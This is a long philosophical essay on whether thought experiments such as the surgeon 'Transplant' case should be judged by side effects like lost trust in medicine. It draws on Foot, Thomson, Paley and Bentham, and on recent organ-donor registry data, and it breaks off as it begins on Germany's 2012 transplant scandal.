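# Should Ethical Thought Experiments Be Judged by Their Real-World Side Effects?

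## The dispute, and the surgeon case it turns on

A thought experiment in ethics is an imagined case, described in a few fixed details, that people use to draw out or test a moral judgement. Usually the reader has to judge someone's choice between two outcomes, such as one death or five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) points out that much of ethics rests on the results of such cases. Yet readers disagree about what should go into the judgement. Some include effects beyond the story. Killing one person to save five would also change how far people trust one another and what the next person feels free to do, and these effects might decide which choice is better. Others answer that including them changes the question. This argument comes up repeatedly over a case about a surgeon with five dying patients.

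### The surgeon and the trolley

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) asked in a single sentence why people do not feel justified in killing someone to get "spare parts" for patients who need them. She compared this with another hospital case, in which a doctor is about to give one patient the whole supply of a scarce drug when five more arrive, each of whom could live on a fifth of the dose. Foot thought people feel bound to let the one patient die in the drug case, which raises the question of why we should not also kill one person to save several.

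An earlier pair of cases in the same paper has the same structure. In one, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on the first and one man on the second. In the other, a judge faces rioters who hold five hostages and want somebody punished for a crime. Nobody knows who did it, but the judge could frame an innocent man and have him executed. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man, and that most people would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man.

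Hallvard Lillehammer, in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, traces the pairing of the tram and the hospital to a 1976 paper by Judith Jarvis Thomson. She asks there why Edward, the driver, may turn his trolley while David, the surgeon, may not "cut up his healthy specimen", and she names the puzzle the trolley problem. Her fullest version is in Thomson (1985), an article also titled *The Trolley Problem*. In it, a surgeon whose transplants always succeed has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up, and the surgeon asks him for his organs. The man is sorry for the five but refuses. Thomson asks whether the surgeon may cut him up anyway.

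Thomson reported that everyone she asked about this case, which she called Transplant, said the surgeon may not operate, and that everyone said the trolley driver may turn. Her report was based on conversations, not a survey, and people have doubted it. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, so if only the number of deaths counted, the two verdicts should match. Foot and Thomson built their pairs of cases to find out what else counts.

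Foot answered that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few as he can, whereas the surgeon would be injuring one person in order to help others. Thomson thought this could not be the whole answer, and imagined instead that the driver has fainted and a passer-by stands next to the switch. Throwing it would kill one man, while walking on would only let five die. Foot's rule implies that she should leave the switch alone, but Thomson felt that she may throw it. She explained that the bystander makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, without using means that themselves violate that person's rights, which is not true of the surgeon. Neither philosopher explained the verdict by what would happen to the hospital afterwards.

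Later writers gave the surgeon a second job, as an objection to utilitarianism. Act utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has better total consequences for well-being. The textbook chapter *What Makes Things Right* lays out the objection in steps, using a doctor called Jonathan who secretly kills a patient called Nick:

1. Killing Nick does more for overall happiness than letting him live.
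2. If so, and if act utilitarianism is true, killing Nick was the right thing to do.
3. Killing Nick was not the right thing to do.
4. So act utilitarianism is false.

A case used this way is a counterexample, meaning that a principle implies a verdict about it that people reject on reflection. The third step depends on an intuition, which is a judgement about a case that people make without consciously inferring it from a principle. Jonathan's act just seems wrong, even to the chapter's narrator, who defends act utilitarianism and eventually rejects the third step despite that intuition.

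### "Nobody would go to hospital"

People who meet the surgeon for the first time often go for the first step instead. When the economics site Econlib (2013) posted Thomson's story, one reader suggested that everyone would now be frightened to walk into a clinic, and that this had a lot to do with why the transplant seems wrong. Another wrote that a doctor who took organs on the sly would undermine the trust that people place in anyone who tends them while they are helpless. Both were pointing to side effects: consequences of an act beyond the outcomes named in the case, including its effects on trust, incentives, precedent and institutions. (Writers on double effect, the Catholic doctrine that Foot was examining, use the same words for any harm that a person foresees without aiming at it. The death of the man on the track would be a side effect in their sense. It is not one in this sense,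 because the case names it.)

If the killing leads enough people to avoid doctors, it causes more deaths than it prevents, and act utilitarianism forbids it. The case is then no longer a counterexample, because the theory and the intuition agree. The same reasoning seems to explain why we judge the surgeon and trolley cases differently, since people don't avoid doctors because a driver steered a runaway trolley onto the track with fewer people.

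The usual reply is that this objection misses the point. Thomson was asking whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five, which is a separate question from how frightened the other patients would be. Someone who objects only to the panic would have no objection if the killing caused none. To make that person say whether the surgeon should then go ahead, people who retell the story add stipulations, which are details the author of a case declares true in it. Thomson's story already has several, such as that the organs always take, but none about secrecy. Later versions often add that nobody will suspect the doctor, a line that Practical Ethics' *The Transplant Case in Real Life* (2008) credits to Foot although her paper does not contain it.

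Some Econlib readers proposed instead that a patient who needs a kidney swap with one who needs a lung, or that the surgeon kill one of the sick patients and share the organs among the other four. These proposals add options that the author meant to rule out, and don't concern side effects. The author can exclude them by stipulating that no other rescue is possible. The worry about trust is harder to deal with because it concerns the very act that the surgeon is considering.

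Foot ran into a version of this problem in 1967. She wrote that the judge's act might horrify people because it corrupts justice, which she agreed was very important. So she replaced the judge with a private individual who kills an innocent man and passes him off as the criminal. People are still horrified, though this killer still deceives the public about who committed the crime. Thomson likewise has a case without the surgeon, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large man off a footbridge into its path. Everybody she asked said that this too is wrong. The person who pushes him has no patients to frighten away, which is evidence against the idea that trust in doctors explains the whole reaction. A wider kind of trust might still explain it, such as the trust that lets people stand next to strangers on bridges.

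### Two views of what a case is for

One side holds that no choice is ever isolated. A surgeon acts inside an institution, meaning an activity, such as medicine or punishment, defined by public rules that create offices, powers and penalties. People let a surgeon put them to sleep and open them up because rules govern what surgeons may do to them, and a surgeon who kills a patient for organs breaks those rules as well as ending a life. On this view, a description that mentions only six bodies and an operating table leaves out most of what the surgeon is doing, and a verdict on it is a poor guide to what anyone should do in a hospital. The legal scholar Barbara Fried objects to the whole style of thinking, in which a few people choose between a few actions with fixed results. Lillehammer quotes her complaint about its "intellectual hegemony" in recent moral philosophy. The judgements themselves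 are also open to doubt, because people learned their moral reactions in a world where killing patients has terrible consequences, and it isn't obvious that they can switch those reactions off when an author stipulates that the consequences won't occur.

Those on the other side hold that we learn from moral reasoning only by isolating one factor at a time. Real choices differ in dozens of ways at once, so when two get different verdicts, nobody can tell which difference was responsible. Foot, for example, compares a tram driver who foresees a death with a judge who aims at one. If the man on the track manages to cling to the side of the tunnel, the driver does not get down and kill him, but the judge has to make sure that his victim dies. In real life, then, aiming at a death usually goes together with a greater certainty that it will happen, and a person who condemns the judge might be reacting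 to either. Foot wanted to know whether the aim matters in itself, so she treated both deaths as certain, while admitting that such certainty hardly ever exists in real life. Physicists reason in the same way about frictionless planes, although nobody can build one.

Foot needed all else to be equal, meaning that the options differ only in the ways the case mentions. Thomson used nearly the same phrase, "other things being equal", and acknowledged that a person at a real switch could be wrong about it. The five men on the track might be gangsters in workmen's clothes who have tied the sixth man to the other line, hoping somebody will turn the trolley onto him. She called this a moral risk and set it aside because the driver and the bystander run it equally.

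Two terms from the study of experiments help clarify what each side is claiming. A thought experiment has internal validity if people are responding to the factor it was built to test. It has external validity if the verdict also holds for the real situations to which people apply it. If readers condemn the surgeon partly because they can't help picturing a scandal, that weakens the case's internal validity, because their response doesn't show what they think about killing one to save five. If they put the scandal out of their minds completely and still condemn him, whether that verdict carries over to a real hospital, with real patients and newspapers, is a question of external validity. Foot's method aims at internal validity. People who object that nobody would go to hospital are usually questioning external validity, which is one reason the two sides so often argue about different questions.

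Utilitarians disagree about which effects on trust count. An act utilitarian must count the effects of this one operation, including the chance that people will hear about it. Rule utilitarians hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences, so they ask what would happen if people generally accepted that doctors may take organs from healthy patients who refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism (the family of theories that judge acts by their results), they answer that doctors would misjudge many cases, and that patients who knew the rule would be less likely to seek help when they needed it. They conclude that the operation is wrong even if nobody would ever find out about it. Critics in the same entry think it strange that other doctors' mistakes could make this doctor's act wrong.

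### Which act is right, and why it is right

Two surgeons might both refuse to operate on the young man, but for different reasons. One thinks people would stop coming to hospital if surgeons did such things, while the other thinks the young man has a right not to be killed. They could work together for decades without discovering this disagreement, because in an ordinary hospital both reasons lead to the same decision.

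People confuse the two questions. The operation would wreck trust in medicine, and that is an excellent reason for a real surgeon not to perform it. But anyone who says this is all that makes the killing wrong must also accept further claims, including that the killing would not be wrong if trust were somehow safe. The confusion also runs the other way. A philosopher who shows that the killing would be wrong even with trust intact has not shown that trust is unimportant, or that a real surgeon could ignore it.

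Act utilitarians rely on this distinction more than anyone. They can tell doctors never to kill their patients and still hold that an act's consequences determine whether it is right. On this reading, the principle of utility is a standard for judging acts, and nobody has to calculate utility before acting. *Objections to Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online introduction to the theory, goes further and suggests that ordinary intuitions about right and wrong may concern the norms that fallible people should endorse in practice. If so, much of the conflict between utilitarianism and common sense would disappear. An Econlib reader wrote that killing the young man would be right if every premise of the story were true, with complete certainty and no other consequences, though he was also sure that he could never bring himself to do it.

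One odd case can matter a great deal to a theory of what makes acts right, though a case that will never arise matters much less to a surgeon deciding what to do this afternoon. *What Makes Things Right* explains that a theory meant to settle whether a policy is right can't allow any exceptions. If act utilitarianism were only a useful rule of thumb, a few exceptions would do it no harm, but then showing that a policy increases happiness would never settle whether the policy is right, because it might be one of the exceptions.

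The reason behind a verdict can still matter in practice when circumstances change. Another Econlib reader thought people might accept the killing if a fair and impartial system that everyone knew about chose the donor. Someone whose only objection was fear of rogue surgeons would have to take that proposal seriously and ask whether a public lottery would frighten patients less, while someone who objected on behalf of the young man would want to know whether he had agreed to take part.

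## Asking what a thought experiment is meant to show

To judge a thought experiment, we first need to work out what its author wants it to show. In the surgeon case, that determines whether the frightened patients matter. *Intuitions and Framing Thought Experiments* (2005), a blog post reporting a talk by the philosopher Adrian Walsh, gives the example of someone who argues that eating meat is wrong because it involves killing animals. A critic replies that we can imagine meat grown in a vat. According to the post, this changes the subject, because the argument was about the meat people actually eat. The reply would have been a good one if the first speaker had claimed that eating meat must be wrong in every possible circumstance.

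### Taking a case apart

Brun (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, divides the process into stages. Someone introduces a scenario and a question about it. A reader thinks the scenario through and reaches a result. Somebody then uses that result as a premise in an argument about a target, such as a principle or a theory. Here is the surgeon's case set out in this way:

- Scenario: a surgeon can save five dying patients, but only by killing a healthy young man who has refused to give up his organs.
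- Question: may the surgeon kill him?
- Result: no.
- Argument: if it were always right to save the greater number by killing, the surgeon could kill the young man. He may not. So it is not always right.

This argument needs no account of why the killing is wrong, but Brun's reconstruction of the trolley case does need an account of why the driver may turn. A reader judges that the driver may steer towards the one man, and the author concludes that numbers count morally. That conclusion follows only on the assumption that the difference in numbers is the reason the driver may turn. Similarly, anyone who explains the surgeon's case by the young man's right not to be killed assumes that readers said no because of that right, and not because they imagined people avoiding hospitals. Disputes about side effects are often about an assumption like this, which the author may never have stated.

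### What people use cases for

Brun sorts thought experiments by their function. Epistemic ones give a reason for or against a claim, illustrative ones make an idea easier to grasp, rhetorical ones persuade, and heuristic ones help people come up with ideas or look for factors that might matter. A few have a role within a particular theory, such as John Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Pölzler and Paulo (2021), in *Thought experiments and experimental ethics*, use only the epistemic, illustrative and heuristic functions, and acknowledge that these are sometimes hard to tell apart. In both typologies, one story can have several functions. A slightly different division helps when considering side effects, because they can matter for one epistemic thought experiment and not for another.

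Thought experiments meant as counterexamples are the easiest to deal with. Suppose the target is the principle that it is always right to kill to save the greater number, and somebody objects that patients would stop going to hospital. If he means that this makes the killing wrong, he has found a killing that saves five people and is still wrong, so the principle is false. If he means that the killing doesn't save the greater number once we count the people who will die because they avoided doctors, the author can add that nobody will ever find out. The principle then implies again that it is right for the surgeon to kill. Since the principle is supposed to hold always, it has to hold when the killing stays secret, so pointing out that patients would avoid hospitals doesn't save it.

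Other targets need more care. Act utilitarianism counts the panic too, so a case aimed at it depends on the stipulation of secrecy. Brun also says that a counterexample shows only that something must be revised. He works with reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together. Someone using it may keep the principle and give up the verdict.

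Philosophers also use cases to test a single factor, as Thomson did when she moved the decision from the driver to a bystander. Side effects spoil such a test if they change along with that factor.

An argument from analogy applies a verdict about one situation to another, on the assumption that the two are alike in the ways that matter. In Thomson's story, you wake up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your body for nine months. She expects readers to agree that you may disconnect yourself, and many people take the story as an analogy that supports a woman's right to end a pregnancy. Any important difference between the two situations weakens the analogy, and a side effect can be such a difference. Abortion is a widespread practice, and people on both sides of the debate think the laws on it affect the society around them, but nobody thinks this about disconnecting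 a violinist. Brun notes that the story can also serve as a counterexample to the claim that one person's right to life always outweighs another's right to decide what happens to her body. Readers who agree that you may disconnect yourself must then reject that claim, whatever side effects abortion has.

Peter Singer first used the drowning child as an illustration. In 1972 he argued that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it, and he described a child drowning in a pond to show what this principle requires. Illustrating a principle doesn't support it, so a critic who finds a side effect of wading into the pond hasn't given a reason to reject it. At most, the critic could show that Singer chose a poor illustration, for example because the rescuer would have to leave two toddlers alone on the bank and so would be sacrificing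 something morally significant. Brun points out that people now regularly treat the pond as an argument for giving to the poor, and that Singer later used it to persuade.

Side effects matter most when somebody offers a case as a model of a real decision. If a health minister tells the surgeon's story to defend a law that lets hospitals take organs from healthy people, she has to consider the patients who would stay away from hospitals. She can't stipulate that nobody will find out, because laws are public. Stoner and Swartwood (2017), in *Fanciful Examples*, make a similar point with Jean Valjean, who steals bread to feed his nieces and nephews in *Les Misérables*. Anyone who thinks he was right has to give up the belief that theft is always wrong. But it would be a mistake to conclude that theft should be legal, partly because legalizing it would put everybody else's bread at risk. People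 have made the same mistake with imagined cases of torture.

### When a counterexample works

Stoner and Swartwood also say what a case needs to change anyone's mind. Most people in the intended audience must be able to form a definite belief about it and still stand behind that belief after some reflection. The belief must really conflict with the one the author is attacking.

Stoner and Swartwood take their examples of failed thought experiments from well-known philosophers. Derek Parfit asks you to imagine that you and your child are trapped in collapsing wreckage. You could save the child by using a woman called Black as a shield, in which case she would lose a leg, and you could save yourself too if she lost the other leg, but you choose to save only the child. Stoner and Swartwood cannot say whether this is wrong. Another of Parfit's characters cares about pain on every day except future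 Tuesdays, so he would rather have agony next Tuesday than mild pain on Wednesday. Readers quickly call him irrational, but they shouldn't put much trust in that verdict, because it is so hard to imagine being him. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with one who, for the same reason, watches his cousin drown. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels inferred that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He was arguing against doctors who will let a patient die but refuse to kill one. Those doctors can agree that the two men are equally bad, because their position only requires the difference to matter for terminally ill patients.

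The strangeness of the story matters much less. Stoner and Swartwood describe an alien with a snout who lands and asks the way to the library, and they expect every reader to decide easily whether we may kill and eat it.

Imagining that the surgeon's act would leave hospitals empty can make a reader less confident in her verdict on the surgeon. If the thought experiment is meant to challenge act utilitarianism, imagining this can also remove the conflict between the theory and her verdict.

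### Crain's objections

Crain (2023) makes a more general attack in *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy*. He uses "trolley method" to mean giving readers a case with a few fixed options, each of which seems morally bad, and drawing conclusions from their answers. The surgeon case is one of his examples.

People in these cases decide as if they were in a voting booth, alone with two boxes and a single token. Crain thinks most real decisions are more like walking round the edge of a circular swimming pool, which he used to do as a boy with a friend's mother and sister, who did it for exercise. After ten minutes they had built up a current that carried him along, and when they turned round he could hardly move against it. People's past actions make some actions easy and keep others from occurring to them.

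He tells the story of Terry Dobson, an aikido student who was about to fight a violent drunk on a Tokyo train. An old man called the drunk over and asked about his family, and soon the drunk was sobbing about his dead wife. After three years of training eight hours a day, Dobson had seen the drunk as an opponent and never considered talking to him. This is close to the view that no choice is isolated, but here the side effect of an act is on the person who does it, because it shapes what he will do next time.

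Crain also objects that life-and-death cases leave out most of moral life, such as writing thank-you cards, visiting elderly parents and behaving decently at work. Such choices are rarely urgent, and it would be a mistake to make them by calculation, for example by working out the morally optimal length of a lunch with a friend.

Crain's remaining objection is that authors describe the person who acts so thinly that readers fill in the rest without noticing. He asks his students whether Smith, an unarmed bystander, must step in to stop a violent attack. A considerable majority say yes, but they say no when the bystander is an elderly grandfather with a cane, or a small woman whose much larger husband is the victim. When asked to describe Smith, they overwhelmingly describe an able-bodied man, though the case doesn't include those details. Crain doesn't present this as a rigorous experiment,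 and his students had just been reading Virginia Held, a philosopher who criticises the idea of a featureless moral agent. Still, it is hard to deny that a bystander's strength affects what we can ask of them.

### The reply, and what it leaves open

Stoner and Swartwood (2025), in *In Defense of the Trolley Method*, answer that philosophers use these cases to test beliefs, not to model ordinary decisions. People then apply the improved beliefs in ordinary life. They compare this to a randomized trial of a cancer drug. Doctors rely on the trial's results to plan a patient's treatment, but it would be absurd for a doctor to reject the trial because it didn't resemble a conversation with a patient.

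Their main example comes from Peter Unger. Bob has put his retirement savings into a Bugatti and parked it just beyond a railway siding. He sees a train heading for a child trapped on the main track. He can send the train down the siding, where it will wreck the car, and he decides not to. Nearly everyone finds this monstrous. Unger was arguing against the belief that large sacrifices for strangers are admirable but never a duty. Few people will ever face Bob's choice, but many hold that belief when they draw up a monthly budget, so the case does bear on the ordinary decisions that Crain says the method ignores.

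Extreme cases can also make ordinary ones clearer. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another that has no prize behind it. Many people wrongly think switching to the remaining door is pointless. If there are a hundred doors and the host opens ninety-eight empty ones, they see at once that they should switch. As for the featureless agent, Stoner and Swartwood rewrite the surgeon as Sara, a divorced mother of two with huge student loans and a strained relationship with her parents. These details make no difference to whether she should murder a bystander to save five of her patients.

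This is a good reply when the case is a counterexample. Nobody needs to know how surgeons usually make decisions to see that "always" was too strong. The reply does less to answer the complaint about attention, because thought experiments can work well while the people who use them neglect every question that needs a different method. The comparison with drug trials also leaves room for criticism. A doctor can't object that a trial is unlike a consultation, but she can ask whether the people in it were like her patient and whether the drug has effects that nobody measured. Bob's case shows that morality can require a large sacrifice for a stranger, but it doesn't settle whether morality requires a particular donation this month.

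Critics have the most scope to object when an author doesn't say what a case is meant to show. Stoner and Swartwood mention in a footnote that Unger also used Bob's case as evidence for a general explanation of our judgements, and that Singer used it for an analogy. Listing the differences between Bob and a charitable donor is a relevant response to the analogy, but not to the counterexample.

Even the purpose of the surgeon case is open to dispute. In 2017 Stoner and Swartwood said it targeted utilitarianism and the belief that morality requires us to save as many lives as possible. In 2025 they said it targeted the belief that it is permissible to kill one person to save five. Patients' fear is relevant to the earlier targets, because it would lead to deaths and unhappiness, but not to the later one. Stoner and Swartwood also acknowledge in the 2025 paper that scholars still disagree about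 how to describe Thomson's method.

Crain defines the trolley method broadly enough to include using a case to decide how to act in a supposedly similar real situation. Stoner and Swartwood call that an abuse of the tool, so the two sides have little to disagree about here. Walsh's *A Moderate Defence of the Use of Thought Experiments in Applied Ethics* (2011) also defends only some uses.

If an author doesn't say what a thought experiment is meant to show, the best clue is the conclusion drawn from it. According to the summary on PhilPeople's *Guy Crain* page, Crain argues in a 2026 paper that cases in which someone seems to need violence to stop an attack leave out better, pacifist alternatives. If an author uses such a case to conclude only that violence is not always wrong, he can stipulate that nothing else will work, and the missing alternatives don't matter. If he concludes that people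 should be ready to use violence when someone threatens them, the alternatives matter a great deal, and so does what it would be like to live among people who are all ready to use it.

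## Working out the side effects and their size

The objection that nobody would go to hospital depends on how many people would die as a result. The surgeon kills one person and saves five, so the objection succeeds only if the operation leads to at least four more deaths elsewhere, and the objector should be able to explain roughly how it would. Utilitarians were working on this kind of answer long before organ transplants were possible.

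### Paley's assassin and Bentham's robber

The English clergyman William Paley, in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785), held that whatever is expedient is right, and then raised an objection to this principle. He imagined a rich landowner who uses his fortune to bully and corrupt everyone around him, and whose heir is wise and generous. Killing the landowner seems useful, and therefore right. Paley kept the principle and still rejected the assassination, because he denied that it would be useful.

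His reason was that bad consequences come in two kinds, particular and general. The particular consequences are the harm the act directly causes, here the landowner's fright, pain and death, and the distress of his family and dependents. The general consequence is the violation of a useful rule, here that only public authority may put anyone to death for his crimes. Anyone who excuses this assassin must excuse everybody who kills from the same motive, and each person's life would then depend on what his neighbours think of him.

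To estimate a general consequence, Paley asked what would happen if people were generally allowed to do the same thing. One forged guinea costs somebody a guinea, but general forgery would put an end to money. One burglary of an empty house deprives the owner of some candlesticks, but if burglary were generally allowed, nobody could safely leave a house empty.

The gap in this argument is that one forged coin doesn't have the effects that universal forgery would. Paley noticed the problem and asked whether it was fair to blame a single act for the mischief of a thousand. He answered that the reason for prohibiting an act is proportional to the mischief of tolerating all acts like it. That is a good reason to have a law against forgery, but it doesn't show that one forged guinea does the damage of a thousand. It is a separate choice whether to judge the surgeon's act by its own effects or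 by those of a general permission. The calculation below uses only the act's own effects.

Jeremy Bentham's account is more useful for that purpose. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he divided the harm of an act into primary harm, which falls on particular people, and secondary harm, which spreads to the whole community or to some other group whose members nobody can individually identify. His example is a highway robbery. The primary harm is that you lose your money and fear for your safety, your creditor goes unpaid, your son misses the sum he was expecting, and your father has to help you out. The secondary harm falls on other people who use the road. They begin to worry when the newspapers report the robbery, which Bentham called the alarm, and they run a greater risk of being robbed themselves, which he called the danger.

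Alarm and danger can each occur without the other. A false report of a robbery alarms a safe neighbourhood, and robbers may be approaching a neighbourhood that has heard nothing.

In Transplant, the young man's death and his family's grief are primary harm. The alarm is what other patients feel when they read about the operation, and the danger is the chance that one of them dies in the same way. If the surgeon keeps his secret and means to do it again, there is danger without alarm. Bentham thought alarm could add up to more than the primary harm, because so many people feel it, even if each feels only a little. Alarm about a hospital also causes further deaths, because frightened people stay away from doctors and some of them die of illnesses that a doctor would have caught.

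The best argument from side effects relies on a difference in scale. The surgeon can save only five people, because he has one body to take organs from, but a loss of trust in medicine can harm anyone who might ever need it. An effect too small to notice in any one person can therefore outweigh the lives saved. If ten million people hear about the killing and one in a million of them dies from avoiding doctors, ten people die, which is more than twice the operation's net gain of four lives.

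### How one operation could cost lives elsewhere

Most of these effects depend on the killing being discovered. The surgeon needs anaesthetists, nurses and people to look after five recipients, and the young man's family will want to know why he never came home from his check-up. Suppose twenty people know enough to expose the surgeon, and each independently has a 95% chance of never telling anyone. The chance that all twenty stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of discovery. If the killing is discovered, the surgeon also goes to prison, the hospital probably suspends its transplants, and patients who were relying on either have to wait.

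Lost trust affects at least two groups. Patients put off appointments, and in this story healthy patients have most to fear, because the victim had come for a routine check-up. People who had agreed to donate their organs after death may also withdraw their consent, leaving the surgeon with fewer organs rather than more.

Incentives change when an act alters what other people stand to gain or lose. Bentham argued that a past robbery gives nobody a new motive to rob, since the next robber could have made the same profit without it. His argument may not hold in a hospital, which might promote a surgeon whose patients do well and so give his colleagues a reason to copy him. Patients' incentives change too. A healthy man with a common blood type has a reason not to disclose it, and someone who needs a kidney has less reason to ask a sister for one.

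Precedent influences people who already have a motive to offend. According to Bentham, one robbery can lead to another by suggesting the idea and making it look easy, or by weakening what holds people back. Each offender who escapes punishment makes punishment look less certain. Each offender also shows that they don't share the general indignation, which makes it a little less shameful to be the next. If the courts punish the surgeon, the crime no longer makes punishment look less certain, so discovery can reduce the danger while increasing the alarm.

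Exact imitation wouldn't count against the surgeon's act on a utilitarian view, because another surgeon who kills one patient and saves five also saves a net four lives. The precedent causes a net loss of life only when imitators do worse, for example because the transplants fail or the patients would have recovered anyway. Paley's point about excuses is relevant here, because an excuse that covers a surgeon who is right about his patients will also appeal to surgeons who merely think they are right.

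The act may also change the person who does it, even if nobody else knows. Paley thought that people act more from habit than from reflection. A wise man, in his view, will therefore sometimes give to a beggar even when he doubts that the gift does any good, to protect his own habit of compassion. Bentham's example is a man who gets drunk once without harm but is then more disposed to do it again. A surgeon who has killed a patient for an excellent reason may be willing to kill another for a weaker one. Or he may become unable to operate, which would be a loss to his other patients. This effect is probably the hardest to put a number on.

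### The break-even calculation

Let p be the probability that the killing becomes public, and L the number of additional deaths that will follow if it does. The operation saves a net four lives but causes p × L additional deaths in expectation, so it does more harm than good when p × L is greater than 4. The table gives the value of L at which the harm equals the benefit.

| Chance that the killing comes out | Additional deaths that cancel the gain |
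|---|---|
| Certain | 4 |
| 1 in 2 | 8 |
| 1 in 10 | 40 |
| 1 in 100 | 400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |

With the twenty possible informers and the resulting 64% chance of exposure, the figure is just over six. Effects that don't depend on discovery, such as the change in the surgeon, need a separate term. If they cause C deaths on average, the operation does more harm than good when p × L + C is greater than 4.

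The four on the right-hand side comes from Thomson's stipulation that the transplants always succeed. If each transplant had only an 80% chance of success, the surgeon would save four people on average and kill one, and the side effects would have to outweigh three lives instead of four. The calculation also counts every life equally, although a young man with decades ahead of him may lose more years than any one recipient gains.

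The table shows why people who disagree only about p can reach different conclusions about the surgeon. If the chance of exposure is one in two, the objector needs only nine deaths in a whole country, which seems plausible. If the chance is one in a million, the number needed is implausibly large. We need evidence about L.

### The Kentucky reports

Nobody has seen how the public reacts to a surgeon like Thomson's, but public confidence in organ donation has fallen several times in recent years, and registries have counted some of the consequences.

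In 2024 a congressional hearing, followed by press reports, described a case from three years earlier. A Kentucky man whom doctors had reportedly declared dead was said to have woken up on the way to the operating room to have his organs removed. The surgery did not go ahead and he survived. According to ABC News' *People opt out of organ donation programs*, an average of 170 people a day left the national donor registry in the week after the coverage, ten times as many as in the same week of 2023. That count excludes the separate state registries and emailed requests. Michigan's organ agency, which usually gets five to ten calls a week from people who want to leave the state's list, got 57.

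The news also reached France, where the law presumes that everyone is a donor unless they have clearly refused. Sign-ups to the French register of refusals rose from about 100 to 1,000 a day. None of the reports concerned French hospitals, so the alarm seems to have spread well beyond any danger.

A larger wave of withdrawals followed in 2025, when The New York Times published investigations of cases in which staff had prepared to recover organs from patients who still showed signs of life. Center for Health Journalism's *Here's who suffers most when thousands opt out of organ donor lists* (2026) reports a 700% increase in withdrawals, citing Donate Life America, the nonprofit that runs the national registry. In Texas, more than 4,200 people withdrew in one week of July. Arizona had over 2,500 removals that month, its highest figure ever.

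*When Headlines Hurt* (Biziorek, Shami and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of 20,000 removals from organ donor registries in July 2025 and examines Google searches around nine news events that year. Searches for how to leave a registry spiked five times, and four of the spikes came on the day of a negative article or just after it. Nine events is a small sample, and a search is even weaker evidence of a lost organ than a removal is. But the timing supports the view that the coverage drove interest in leaving.

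Removals don't include people who never sign up in the first place. Donate Life Kentucky's *Legislative Oversight And Investigations Committee Meeting Request* (2026) lists new registrations in the state where the story began:

| Year | New donors registered in Kentucky (thousands) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 64.5 | not given |
| 2021 | 90.4 | up 40% |
| 2022 | 81.7 | down 10% |
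| 2023 | 85.2 | up 4% |
| 2024 | 87.2 | up 2% |
| 2025 | 75.2 | down 14% |

The fall in 2025 is the largest in the table. The first two months of 2026 look much worse, with 3,610 and 3,186 new names against a monthly average of about 6,270 the year before. Two months are little evidence, though, particularly as the driver's licensing offices sent their data in monthly batches and a name could enter the count weeks after the person had agreed. Registrations were also lower still in 2020, before any of this had come out.

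In August 2026 the federal government moved to shut down Network for Hope, which coordinates organ recovery in Kentucky. ABC News' *US moves to shut a Kentucky organ donation group, citing safety failures* (2026) reports an allegation that in 2021 Network for Hope's predecessor pressed a hospital to proceed with plans to withdraw a man's life support and recover his organs, although he seemed to be waking from a drug overdose. Network for Hope strongly disagreed with the decision and said it would appeal. It also said it had introduced a safeguard that lets anyone, including a relative, call a pause in planning a donation. Kentucky has since made such a pause compulsory, and the national transplant network is drafting a similar nationwide rule.

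### From removals to lost donors

Most people who leave a donor registry would never have become donors. Only about 1% of deaths happen in a way that allows organ donation, according to ABC News, and a little under 1% of Americans die in any one year. Of the 20,000 people who reportedly left in July 2025, we should expect fewer than 200 to die within a year, and about two of those to be possible donors. Over their lifetimes, about 200 of the 20,000 would be possible donors. Some of them will have changed their minds again by then, and the families of others will agree to donation anyway.

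Yet the number of deceased organ donors in the United States did fall in 2025. OPTN/SRTR, the national transplant network and its statistical registry, reports 16,989 donors in 2024, up 4% on the year before. UNOS, a nonprofit that serves the transplant system, gives a figure of 16,550 for 2025 in *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) and describes this as the first fall in more than a decade.

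Registry removals in one summer can explain only a handful of the roughly 440 missing donors. If lost trust explains the rest, it most likely did so mainly by leading families to refuse donation when a relative was dying. The nonprofit Kidney Transplant Collaborative names shaken confidence and registry withdrawals as two of three likely causes. The third is that organ recovery groups may have become more cautious under scrutiny from investigators and lawyers. That caution would also be a side effect of the scandal, but not a loss of public trust, and some of it may have protected patients.

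The timing doesn't suggest a simple link between the removals and the decline in donations either. *Transplant problems and public support for organ donation* (2026) quotes the Collaborative's report, which shows that the number of kidneys recovered from deceased donors held steady through the first half of 2025, despite the wave of removals the previous autumn. The decline began in June, so the removals in July can't have started it. OPTN/SRTR also found that drug deaths accounted for a larger share of donors than a decade earlier, so a drop in fatal overdoses could reduce the number of kidneys recovered without any loss of trust.

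Patients lost less than one would expect from the drop in deceased donors. Surgeons performed a record 49,064 transplants in 2025, up from 48,150 in 2024 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Public mistrust linked to drop in deceased donor organ donations* (2026). Liver transplants rose by nearly 8%. Kidney transplants fell by only about 100 (102 by UNOS's count and 116 by the Collaborative's), partly because hospitals discarded fewer kidneys and more living people donated one.

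### The German scandal of 2012

Some German doctors did something closer to what Thomson's surgeon does. In the summer of 2012 the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed that they had falsified data to move their own patients up the waiting list for organs, at the expense of other people on the list. *Impact of gender and professional education on attitudes towards financial incentives* names liver transplant clinics in Göttingen, Münster, Munich and Leipzig where a medical commission found breaches of the law.

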